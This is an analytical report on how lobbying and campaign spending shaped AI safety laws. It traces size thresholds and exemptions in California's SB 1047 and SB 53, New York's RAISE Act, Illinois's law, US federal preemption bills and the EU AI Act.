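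The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports regulating AI and data centres, won all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

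These results are little help in judging whether the money worked. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, so a committee's record depended partly on how many Republicans it had backed. Chow found that anger about data centres helped shape some key races. But in a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, more voters named corruption and the cost of living as important to their vote than named AI. Although both writers work at the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

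Win rates are even less informative, because a committee can choose easy races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, reported winning 86 of 93 races. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The records also miss a lot of the money. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, yet the whole light-regulation side spent only $27.9 million directly on candidates. That leaves around $50 million for everything else, from staff to general advertising. Sledge (2026) traced part of it in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's summary of his analysis, *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), says more than $30 million went through newly created Delaware corporations.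 A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

In the tariff data, firms' donations to the president's party predicted who won exclusions two years later. A similar test for AI would have to wait for votes in the Congress that takes office in January 2027. It would also be harder to interpret, because the networks mostly fought over whether to regulate AI and who should do it. A legislator could take money from either network and still have no view on whether a threshold should be $500 million or $100 million.

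### What each group asked for

Position papers are the best source on particular exemptions. One of the most detailed is *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register that dates from just before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Its text does not name an author, but its requests suggest it came from a large company that both develops models and hosts them for others.

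The author wanted the EU to raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, preferably before the duties began. Going by the April 2025 count of public models mentioned earlier, the change would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from all but two of about 30 models. The threshold is still 10^25.

Other requests in the paper look technical but would also have changed who is covered:

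- Developers would not have to count the computation they use to generate synthetic training data. A developer close to the threshold could then fall below it without changing its model.
- A firm that modifies someone else's model would not have to add the original training to its own. Suppose the original took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the firm adds 2 × 10^23. The sum is just over 10^25, so a small company could take on the heaviest duties after a minor change. The author adds that firms might skip safety improvements to avoid this, which is a good argument.
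- Developers could show through tests of a model's capabilities that it belongs outside the category, instead of relying on computation alone.
- An open-source model would keep its exemption even if firms charged for hosting or adapting it, as long as the licence allowed them to.

Corporate Europe Observatory published or quoted many of the requests companies made in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act. The table combines those with the 2025 paper, the aims of the two American campaign networks, and *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint paper by GitHub, Hugging Face and other open-source organisations. The entries are examples, not a representative sample. A dash means the request did not concern that subject.

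| Group | Thresholds and coverage of models | Open source | Sectors and uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | Microsoft: cover only the most capable models, and exempt models not placed on the market. Google: reject a special tier for advanced models | — | Microsoft and OpenAI: regulate applications, not the technology |
| Unnamed large company, 2025 | Raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and allow capability tests as an alternative | Keep the exemption when others charge for hosting. Do not count Llama 4's licence as open source | — |
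| Open-source developers and platforms | GitHub, Hugging Face and others: make duties for foundation models proportionate | Exempt people who share components in public repositories | — |
| Start-ups and investors | An adviser to the French start-up Mistral: the proposed duties would in effect ban European language models. Andreessen and Horowitz's network: one light national law in place of state laws | — | — |
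| Companies that use AI | 150 European companies: the duties for foundation models would cost too much | — | Uber: assess AI used in employment case by case. Snap: objected to a high-risk label for sorting people by biometric data |
| Safety and civil society groups | European Digital Rights: the Parliament's rules for foundation models are too narrow. Public First: stronger safeguards | — | Over 100 groups: do not let companies decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk |

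Most of the companies asked for relief from duties they would have faced, as the theory predicts. Granting all their requests would have left very little of the law. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted duties to apply to uses of AI, while Uber and Snap objected to how the law classified their own uses.

The request from Andreessen and Horowitz's network is the broadest in the table, because a national law that overrides state laws works like an exemption for every developer from every state duty. How much it would weaken protection depends on the duties in the national law.

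Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, coded responses to the European Commission's public consultation. Every type of respondent supported some regulation, but businesses wanted looser rules than other groups. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This fits the prediction that exemptions follow national economic aims, although it shows only what groups asked for.

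### Where AI companies disagree

Google and Microsoft both wanted light duties for foundation models, but in October 2023 they took opposite positions on how to get them. Negotiators were considering a top tier, with outside audits, for the most capable models. Microsoft accepted the idea of covering those models and argued for exempting all the others. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier.

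Microsoft's position would have exempted smaller competitors and kept duties for Microsoft itself, which an estimate at the time put among the ten or so companies the top tier would cover. But a narrow tier was milder than the member states' version of the Act, which Microsoft had complained would treat many general-purpose systems as high-risk. A large company may endorse an exemption for its rivals because the alternative is stricter, as in the earlier example of a developer facing a tougher bill.

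Companies' interests also differ over open models. The 2025 paper called for a generous exemption for models under standard open-source licences but argued that the licence of Meta's Llama 4 did not qualify. If the EU agreed, Meta would have to produce extra documentation, while companies using standard licences would not. The same request can therefore widen an exemption for some developers and narrow it for a competitor, which a total for the industry's lobbying would not show.

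The sharpest split is over whether to have strong rules at all. Anthropic has backed a network that wants strong rules, while OpenAI's president has funded one that doesn't want them. Adding their spending together would give a large figure for "AI industry influence" but wouldn't show that the money supports opposing sides.

### Linking a request to a clause

One way to connect lobbying with exemptions is to compare the wording a company proposed with the wording lawmakers adopted. Tran and colleagues report that computational studies of American agency rules have found, at best, weak associations between what commenters asked for and what the final rules contained. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules in which Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

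The AI Act offers good material for such a comparison. Meta gave member states a 134-page document covering dozens of articles, with the three EU institutions' drafts side by side and its own wording in a fourth column. Researchers could mark each suggestion as adopted or refused, which would give them the kind of record of both successes and failures that made the tariff studies possible.

Similar wording in a lobbying paper and a law would still be weak evidence of influence. Microsoft's paper asking the EU to focus on the most capable models is dated October 13, 2023. The public learned four days later that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft already knew. If so, the company may have been asking for something it expected to get, but a comparison of texts would have counted any resulting match as a lobbying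 success.

Unlike a tariff application, most lobbying reports do not identify the exemption a firm wanted. They can show that a developer lobbied on an AI bill, but not whether it asked for a revenue threshold of $500 million, a different figure or no threshold at all. More registers like Germany's would help, because they attach the request to the lobbyist's entry.

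## Legislative records: size thresholds in US bills

Researchers can learn when each exemption appeared from successive drafts of a bill, but not from lobbying reports. California's committees also publish staff analyses that explain amendments and reprint letters from supporters and opponents. The size thresholds in the American frontier AI laws changed several times before enactment, so researchers have several changes to explain.

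### Tracing an amendment to its cause

Researchers compare each version of a bill with the one before it and list the differences. For each difference, they look for anyone who had asked for the change and check that the request came first. Then they work out what the record should look like under each rival explanation. A size threshold has four main ones:

- **Lobbying.** The change should follow a request from an organised group, go in the direction the group wanted and be missing from the sponsors' first draft.
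- **The sponsors' own design.** The threshold should be in the first draft, and the sponsors should defend it.
- **Protecting start-ups.** The threshold should spare firms that would struggle to afford the duties, and legislators should give that reason at the time.
- **Matching other states.** A later law should repeat an earlier law's figures, including any that look arbitrary.

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a legislator who wants to protect start-ups may get both the idea of a size threshold and the number from a company.

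This method can't prove that a request caused a change. Groups write public letters for an audience, so a trade association may attack a clause in writing but accept it in a meeting. Legislators sometimes make concessions before anyone asks, and they often make many at once. The record is more useful for ruling out explanations, mainly through timing, since a state can't have copied a figure that nobody had proposed yet.

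### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required much more of developers than the later laws do. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the main duties. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down. They would have needed independent audits later, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines for serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. If that computation cost $140 million, the maximum fines would have been $14 million and $42 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

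Wiener's first draft set a compute threshold and also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. He later dropped the performance clause and added the cost test, which let a start-up tell from its budget that the bill did not cover it.

At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, the cost test would have exempted almost nobody, because a developer that met the compute threshold would also have spent more than $100 million. But a fixed sum buys more computation as chips get cheaper. If rental prices halved, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Models between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations would then become exempt unless the state board that the bill created changed the definition. The performance clause would have had the opposite effect, covering smaller models as training methods improved.

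Developers of open-weight models also complained that once they publish a model's weights, they cannot recall them or control what others do with them. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled. It also treated a modified model as a new one, with its own responsible developer, if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much computation would have cost about $42 million at the same price, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference until prices fell by about three quarters. The original developer remained responsible for modifications below either threshold, which are much more common.

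These changes came after open-source developers and investors complained, as the lobbying explanation predicts. However, a developer can't shut down a copy of its model on someone else's computer, so a careful legislator would have fixed the shutdown duty as soon as anyone pointed out the problem. In this case the lobbyists probably gave Wiener useful information, much as some tariff applicants informed trade officials.

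The amendments did not win over the main opponents, who included Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also lobbied against the bill, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

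Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict on large models that did harmless jobs.

Both objections are reasons to test for risk or use rather than size. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. If he had mainly objected to judging models by size, he would be expected to have vetoed SB 53 too. He more likely vetoed SB 1047 because of how much it demanded of developers, since those demands changed far more between the two bills than the thresholds did.

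He may also have changed his mind. After the veto he appointed an expert group led by Li and two others. In its report, the group accepted training compute as a first filter for deciding which developers deserve closer attention, but it rejected tests based on developer size. Its advice therefore does not account for the size test in SB 53.

### How SB 53 got a $500 million threshold

Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 as little more than a whistleblower bill, and it passed the Senate 37–0 in May. On July 8, three weeks after the expert group's final report, he added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The duties applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

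The same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing, includes a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. The group argued that the compute threshold already meant "no burden on smaller companies". The sponsors' own design is a good explanation for the threshold, since it was in the first version of the safety duties and a sponsor defended it.

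At that hearing Wiener also agreed to a revenue test, which limited the duties to developers earning more than $100 million a year. The committee's staff said the test was meant to protect smaller start-ups. They also noted that Anthropic had mentioned the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules, published on July 7. No other amendment in California's record is as clearly linked to a company's suggestion.

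Anthropic's revenue was well above $100 million, so the law would have covered it while exempting smaller rivals, the opposite of what a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would want. Like the developer facing a stricter bill in the earlier example, it may have wanted a mild law to pass before a tougher one did. It may also have believed what it later told the committee, that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". The committee adopted only the revenue figure, although Anthropic had also suggested an alternative test of around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, which could have covered a well-funded developer with few sales.

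The staff's other argument for the revenue test was weak. They cited the expert group's finding that compute alone is an imperfect guide to risk. But the duties applied only to developers that met both the compute and revenue thresholds, so adding the revenue test could only exempt developers, not catch dangerous models that the compute test missed. The group had also called developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model.

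By September 5 the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The increase was one of 13 changes that the committee's staff wrote had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". All the registered opponents were associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had opposed the bill outright since July. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and a Los Angeles business federation had joined the opposition by September.

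No frontier developer registered opposition to SB 53 under its own name, and only Anthropic registered support. In theory, such different companies would each lobby alone on the clauses that mattered most to them. They either left the bill to their trade associations or made their own requests in private.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent a long letter in July, so readers can compare their requests with the September changes.

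| Change in September 2025 | What the coalition wrote in July |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General loses the power to redefine which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology advises the legislature instead | Objected to the Attorney General's power and wanted legislators to keep control |
| A single, narrower definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out information already available elsewhere | Asked for simpler definitions and for that exclusion |
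| Reasonable statements in good faith no longer count as misleading | Asked for a ban on only intentional or reckless falsehoods |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Objected to classing contractors as employees, but suggested wording that would still have protected them |
| The maximum fine falls from $10 million to $1 million | Asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation first, which the bill does not give |
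| No independent audits | Wrote before the committee added the audits |
| The revenue threshold rises from $100 million to $500 million | Objected to any test of developer size |

The evidence that lobbying shaped the bill is strongest for the change to the Attorney General's power. The coalition had warned against giving the office "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. It had suggested that a yearly review by legislators might work better, and the September version contains something close to that. Saving money was probably not the motive, since the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the Department of Technology's new task might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The coalition's argument was reasonable, because deciding who must follow a law is a major policy choice, but the change makes the thresholds slower to update.

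Dropping the audits also looks like a concession. The committee's staff had proposed them in July but acknowledged doubts about whether enough qualified auditors existed, so they delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the profession time to grow. The delay was a reasonable answer to that concern, so the obvious explanation for dropping the audits altogether is opposition from the companies that would have paid for them.

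The increase in the revenue threshold is harder to explain. In July the coalition asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size", and in September it complained again that the bill left out small developers. Its letters do not always reflect its members' real priorities, but raising the threshold seems a strange way to meet those requests. The increase makes more sense alongside another change in the same round, which imposed some duties on every developer above 10^26 operations.

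| Yearly revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | July 8 text | After the July 16 hearing | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | Full duties | None | Light duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Light duties |
| More than $500 million | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Full duties, without audits |

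A developer with $50 million in revenue had no duties under the July version, but the September version required a basic report and incident reporting, which partly met the coalition's complaint. A developer with $300 million had fewer duties in September than in July. The September version therefore widened the exemption for the middle group but narrowed it for the smallest developers. The largest developers also gained, because legislators weakened the full duties. Legislators did broaden the bill in one way, by redefining a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, down from 100.

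None of the letters the committee printed asked for $500 million. Matching New York's bill cannot explain the figure either, because that bill measured spending on computation at the time. A wish to protect start-ups explains the direction of the change better than its size, since the staff had thought in July that $100 million was enough.

Wiener seemed to have enough votes, since two Assembly committees had approved the bill 12–0 and 10–0 in July. But he still needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill. The public record is consistent with a private request from developers or investors, or a condition from the governor's office, but doesn't show which it was.

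### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, before SB 53 had any size thresholds. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes this first version. It applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if the computation cost more than $5 million. Like SB 1047, the bill banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

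Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the 2026 amendment. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue and kept the exemption for academic research. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

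A developer that spent $150 million training one model and earned $50 million would have had all the duties under New York's 2025 text, but has only the lighter ones under the amended law. California's two-tier system gave some small developers new duties in exchange. New York's amendment gave new duties to almost no one, because at current prices nearly anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations also spends more than $100 million and so was already covered by the original bill.

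According to Morrison Foerster, the amended definition of a frontier model covers only models above 10^26 operations, including later modifications. It has no separate rule for distilled models. New York therefore seems to have given up its protection against distillation, one of the cheaper ways to build a capable model while staying under a compute threshold.

New York most likely chose its $500 million revenue threshold to match California's, since the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Matching rules also save money for companies that operate in both states when they can prepare one set of documents.

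But a desire to match California doesn't explain which rules New York changed. New York still gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its fines for repeat violations are three times as high. It also created an oversight office with the power to write further rules. If New York could keep those differences, it could have kept its spending test. The switch to a revenue test was therefore a choice, and Morrison Foerster does not identify who asked for it. The later campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law, shows that investors and some AI executives disliked the law, but not that they requested this change.

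Copying can also spread the results of lobbying to states where nobody lobbied. If a company privately persuaded California to adopt the $500 million threshold, New York has the exemption that company wanted even if it never contacted anyone in Albany. Researchers who studied each state separately would miss this, because New York's record would show only that the legislature made its law compatible with California's.

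Illinois used the same two numbers in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. Both numbers were already in the version that passed the first chamber. This makes a last-minute concession like California's unlikely and suggests that the sponsors started with the thresholds the other states had agreed on.

Illinois added its own requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028, two years before the start date in a proposal that California dropped. Its legislators evidently did not think that a shortage of auditors ruled out the idea. The revenue threshold may have helped the audit requirement pass, since only large companies will have to pay for audits. If so, the exemption worked as it does in the tariff models, where exemptions let the government set a stricter base rule, but the timing alone cannot show that legislators made such a bargain.

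### Preemption as an exemption from state law

Congress can override state laws through *preemption*. For developers, the effect is like an exemption from the state duties. The single national law that Andreessen and Horowitz's network wants would have a similar effect.

Since 2025, Congress has considered three quite different proposals.

| Proposal | Size test | Effect on state law | What happened |
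|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Largely blocks states from enforcing rules specific to AI, without federal safety duties to replace them | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Large developers: more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Blocks state rules on AI development for three years, and sets federal duties for large developers | Discussion draft |
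| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, with higher tiers based on AI spending | Sets uniform national standards for frontier developers | Introduced in the House and sent to two committees |

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. MultiState reports that the vote came after a last-minute compromise failed, when senators who liked the idea had little reason to defend it. But the proposal's supporters had clearly failed to get the votes they needed.

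The draft Great American AI Act instead proposed a three-year preemption of state laws in exchange for federal requirements on large developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026 with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, also lists a form of third-party audit and whistleblower protections.

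For a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, this could be stricter than California's law, which does not require audits. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though Illinois's governor had not yet signed that state's law, and said state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. But the draft would also override AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a state law on watermarking AI content. Roll Call points out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

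The draft would not affect state laws on how people use or deploy AI. Its largest effect might be on future state laws, because for three years no state could respond to a new danger with its own rules on how developers build models. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that this would turn the states' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling". The restriction would be a serious drawback if Congress were slow to update its own rules.

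Companies say they need protection from a patchwork of state laws. This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI law as a whole, because MultiState was tracking 1,071 AI bills in all 50 states in 2025. It is weaker for frontier safety, where the three state laws have the same thresholds and California and New York require the same framework. A developer that wanted only consistent rules would gain fairly little if those laws were overridden.

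Lobbying explains the support for preemption better than it explains most of the size thresholds, because industry has openly and repeatedly asked for preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many companies and Trump administration officials wanted it. But groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. Companies can want relief from state law and still object to the federal duties that come with it.

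The other opponents came from both parties. DLA Piper note that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". This illustrates the prediction that exemptions do badly when organised groups would lose from them. Preemption would take power from state legislators and undo laws that advocacy groups worked to pass, so it has opponents who know exactly what they would lose. The possible victims of an accident at a small developer have no such group to represent them when legislators raise a revenue threshold.

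Seven weeks later, the same six sponsors introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers models above 10^26 operations, but its higher tiers are now based on how much a developer and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, rather than on revenue.

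A spending test is harder to avoid. Moving a $20 million contract from December to January, as in the earlier example, would no longer help a developer, and delaying an invoice by a month makes little difference to a three-year total. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also counts spending whether a company records it as an immediate cost or spreads it over several years. The test should capture a well-funded laboratory with few sales, which the state revenue thresholds put in the lighter class. It also addresses the California expert group's concern that company-wide figures could include a huge firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

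The definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below a tier could move into it by testing its models more, which could discourage safety work. The effect is probably small compared with the cost of training, and excluding those categories would let developers relabel other spending as safety work.

The sponsors' own judgment seems to explain the switch from revenue to spending better than a wish to match the states or help well-funded start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would focus "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field. To match the states, the sponsors would have kept the threshold of $500 million in revenue. A spending test is also unlikely to be meant as a favour to well-funded start-ups, because their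 spending can be high long before their revenue is. Large firms with high revenue and modest AI budgets would benefit from the switch, however, so it would be worth knowing whether any of them suggested it.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill would let officials adjust its thresholds by rule, the kind of power that California's legislature took away from the state's Attorney General. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government, and state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports.

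The sponsors say the bill would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, which a national standard can do in two ways. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states demand more, so it exempts nobody from a stricter state law, while a *ceiling* stops states from going further. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Congress was weighing a floor while CCIA, one of the groups that opposed SB 53, argued for a single set of rules. The article said technology companies had lost the fight over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut.

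Four of the bill's six sponsors sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees responsible for it, which gives them some influence over its progress. But as of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the July 23 referral. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 5, 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

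## Legislative records: open models and the EU threshold

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models changed more during negotiation than the American size thresholds did. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding safety duties for every *foundation model*, its term for a powerful model that other firms can adapt to many tasks. It made no exception for open-source models. By December, negotiators had agreed on light duties for most models, heavier duties for those above 10^25 FLOP, and an open-source exemption.

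### From Parliament's draft to the December deal

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. That left no obvious place for a model with many purposes. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces how legislators dealt with the problem between June 2022 and December 2023.

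Most EU laws need the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The Council settled its position first, in December 2022. It decided to regulate general-purpose AI but left the Commission to write the detailed duties later. It also exempted developers whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use.

Parliament deleted that exemption. Its June 2023 text required developers of foundation models to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced risks. It also required them to check their training data and write extensive documentation for businesses that built on their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable, and Altman withdrew the remark within two days.

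The two institutions then had to agree on one text. In October Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed a stricter tier for the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italry rejected binding duties for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish *model cards*, short documents describing what a model can and cannot do. The talks nearly collapsed, and the final round lasted about 36 hours.

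| Text | Duties for general-purpose models | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | Some duties, with the details left for later | No exemption |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties for all foundation models | No exemption |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct and model cards | — |
| Commission compromise, November 2023 | Heavier duties above 10^26 FLOP | — |
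| Final deal, December 2023 | Light duties for most models, heavier ones above 10^25 FLOP | Exempt from some duties, unless the model carries systemic risk |

The 10^26 figure in the Commission's compromise comes from Wang. If it is right, negotiators lowered the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, in the last weeks, when developers were supposedly at their most influential. Wang still counts the result as a win for the industry, because GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time. By April 2025 about 30 public models had passed it, so counting models on the day of the deal greatly overstates how much the threshold exempted.

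### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the campaign group that had studied the Brussels meeting records, says two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, weakened the law. Both develop general-purpose models, and the French and German governments saw them as possible European rivals to OpenAI.

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Within about three months it had met the head of the Commission department in charge of the AI Act. It also joined a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said a week earlier. His post suggests that start-ups had unusual influence, but it is unclear from the quoted part whether the announcement concerned the AI Act.

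Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. In that job he called for more regulation, even if it made Europe's rules different from those in the United States. In 2023 he helped start the open letter in which 150 European companies criticized Parliament's text. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory says his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. It reports criticism from French senators, but no official finding that he broke the restrictions.

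Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a retreat with the whole cabinet. The watchdog LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. According to Wang, German ministers went through these arguments one by one. Wang's account is better evidence of influence than the number of meetings, because it shows that ministers at least considered the company's requests.

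In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were already in talks while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the AI Act negotiations, reported that people involved had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end.

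The overlap is a good reason for stricter disclosure rules, but it doesn't show that Mistral was acting for Microsoft. Mistral had raised more than €100 million in its first two months and would have had to obey the law, so it had plenty of reason to lobby without Microsoft's €15 million investment. The large companies may have said less because someone else was making their case.

### Did small firms out-lobby large ones?

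American companies lobbied heavily in the first half of 2023, and Parliament made its text stricter. Two small European companies lobbied in the second half, and the text became weaker. Wang uses *process tracing*, which tests rival explanations against the order of events, much as with the American bills, to compare three possible reasons:

- **Access.** The start-ups could reach their own governments in ways that American companies could not. Wang finds support for this.
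- **Message and tactics.** Wang rejects this explanation, because both groups warned that the law would damage European competitiveness, met officials privately and made threats in public. OpenAI talked of leaving Europe, and Mistral said the Act could kill the company.
- **Credibility.** Officials may have trusted European companies more, although the American ones supplied more technical detail. Wang finds only indirect evidence, since outsiders cannot observe what officials believed.

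American companies had access to governments too, which weakens the case that access explains the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met heads of state in 2023. Meta and Google sat on the same French government advisory committee as Cédric O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments, but acknowledges that many relevant documents are not public.

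The comparison is also unfair to the American companies. They did most of their lobbying while Parliament was writing its own position, and the start-ups did theirs when any deal needed the approval of national governments. This change in decision-makers could explain the different results even if both groups lobbied equally well. The American companies also did not clearly lose. According to Wang, Microsoft proposed in October that a compute threshold should separate ordinary foundation models from advanced ones, which would face stricter duties. It also accepted documentation duties for foundation models, and the final deal had roughly this structure.

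National governments had their own reasons to resist. A Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral noted that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended that the ministry raise its profile on AI because of the media coverage. Ministers and start-ups may therefore have sought each other out equally. Italy took the same position as France and Germany, though neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was Italian.

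This fits the prediction that exemptions follow the economic aims of people in office. The influence of those aims is hard to separate from that of lobbying, because Mistral's existence gave France something to protect whether or not the company ever spoke to Macron. French and German documents from before the summer of 2023 would help separate the two. If they show that the governments already opposed duties on models, the start-ups probably had little effect.

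The Council's voting rules gave these governments a lot of leverage. A law normally needs the support of countries with 65% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy have about 47%. With one more country, they could have blocked the law. The need for their votes may explain the concession better than the amount of lobbying does, as in Gawande and colleagues' model of legislative bargaining.

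The three governments still did not get what they asked for, because the deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models. Someone who knew the lobbying structure in mid-2023 could reasonably have predicted a threshold above anything Mistral and Aleph Alpha had built, but would have found it much harder to predict that Parliament would save any binding duties.

### What the open-source exemption removes

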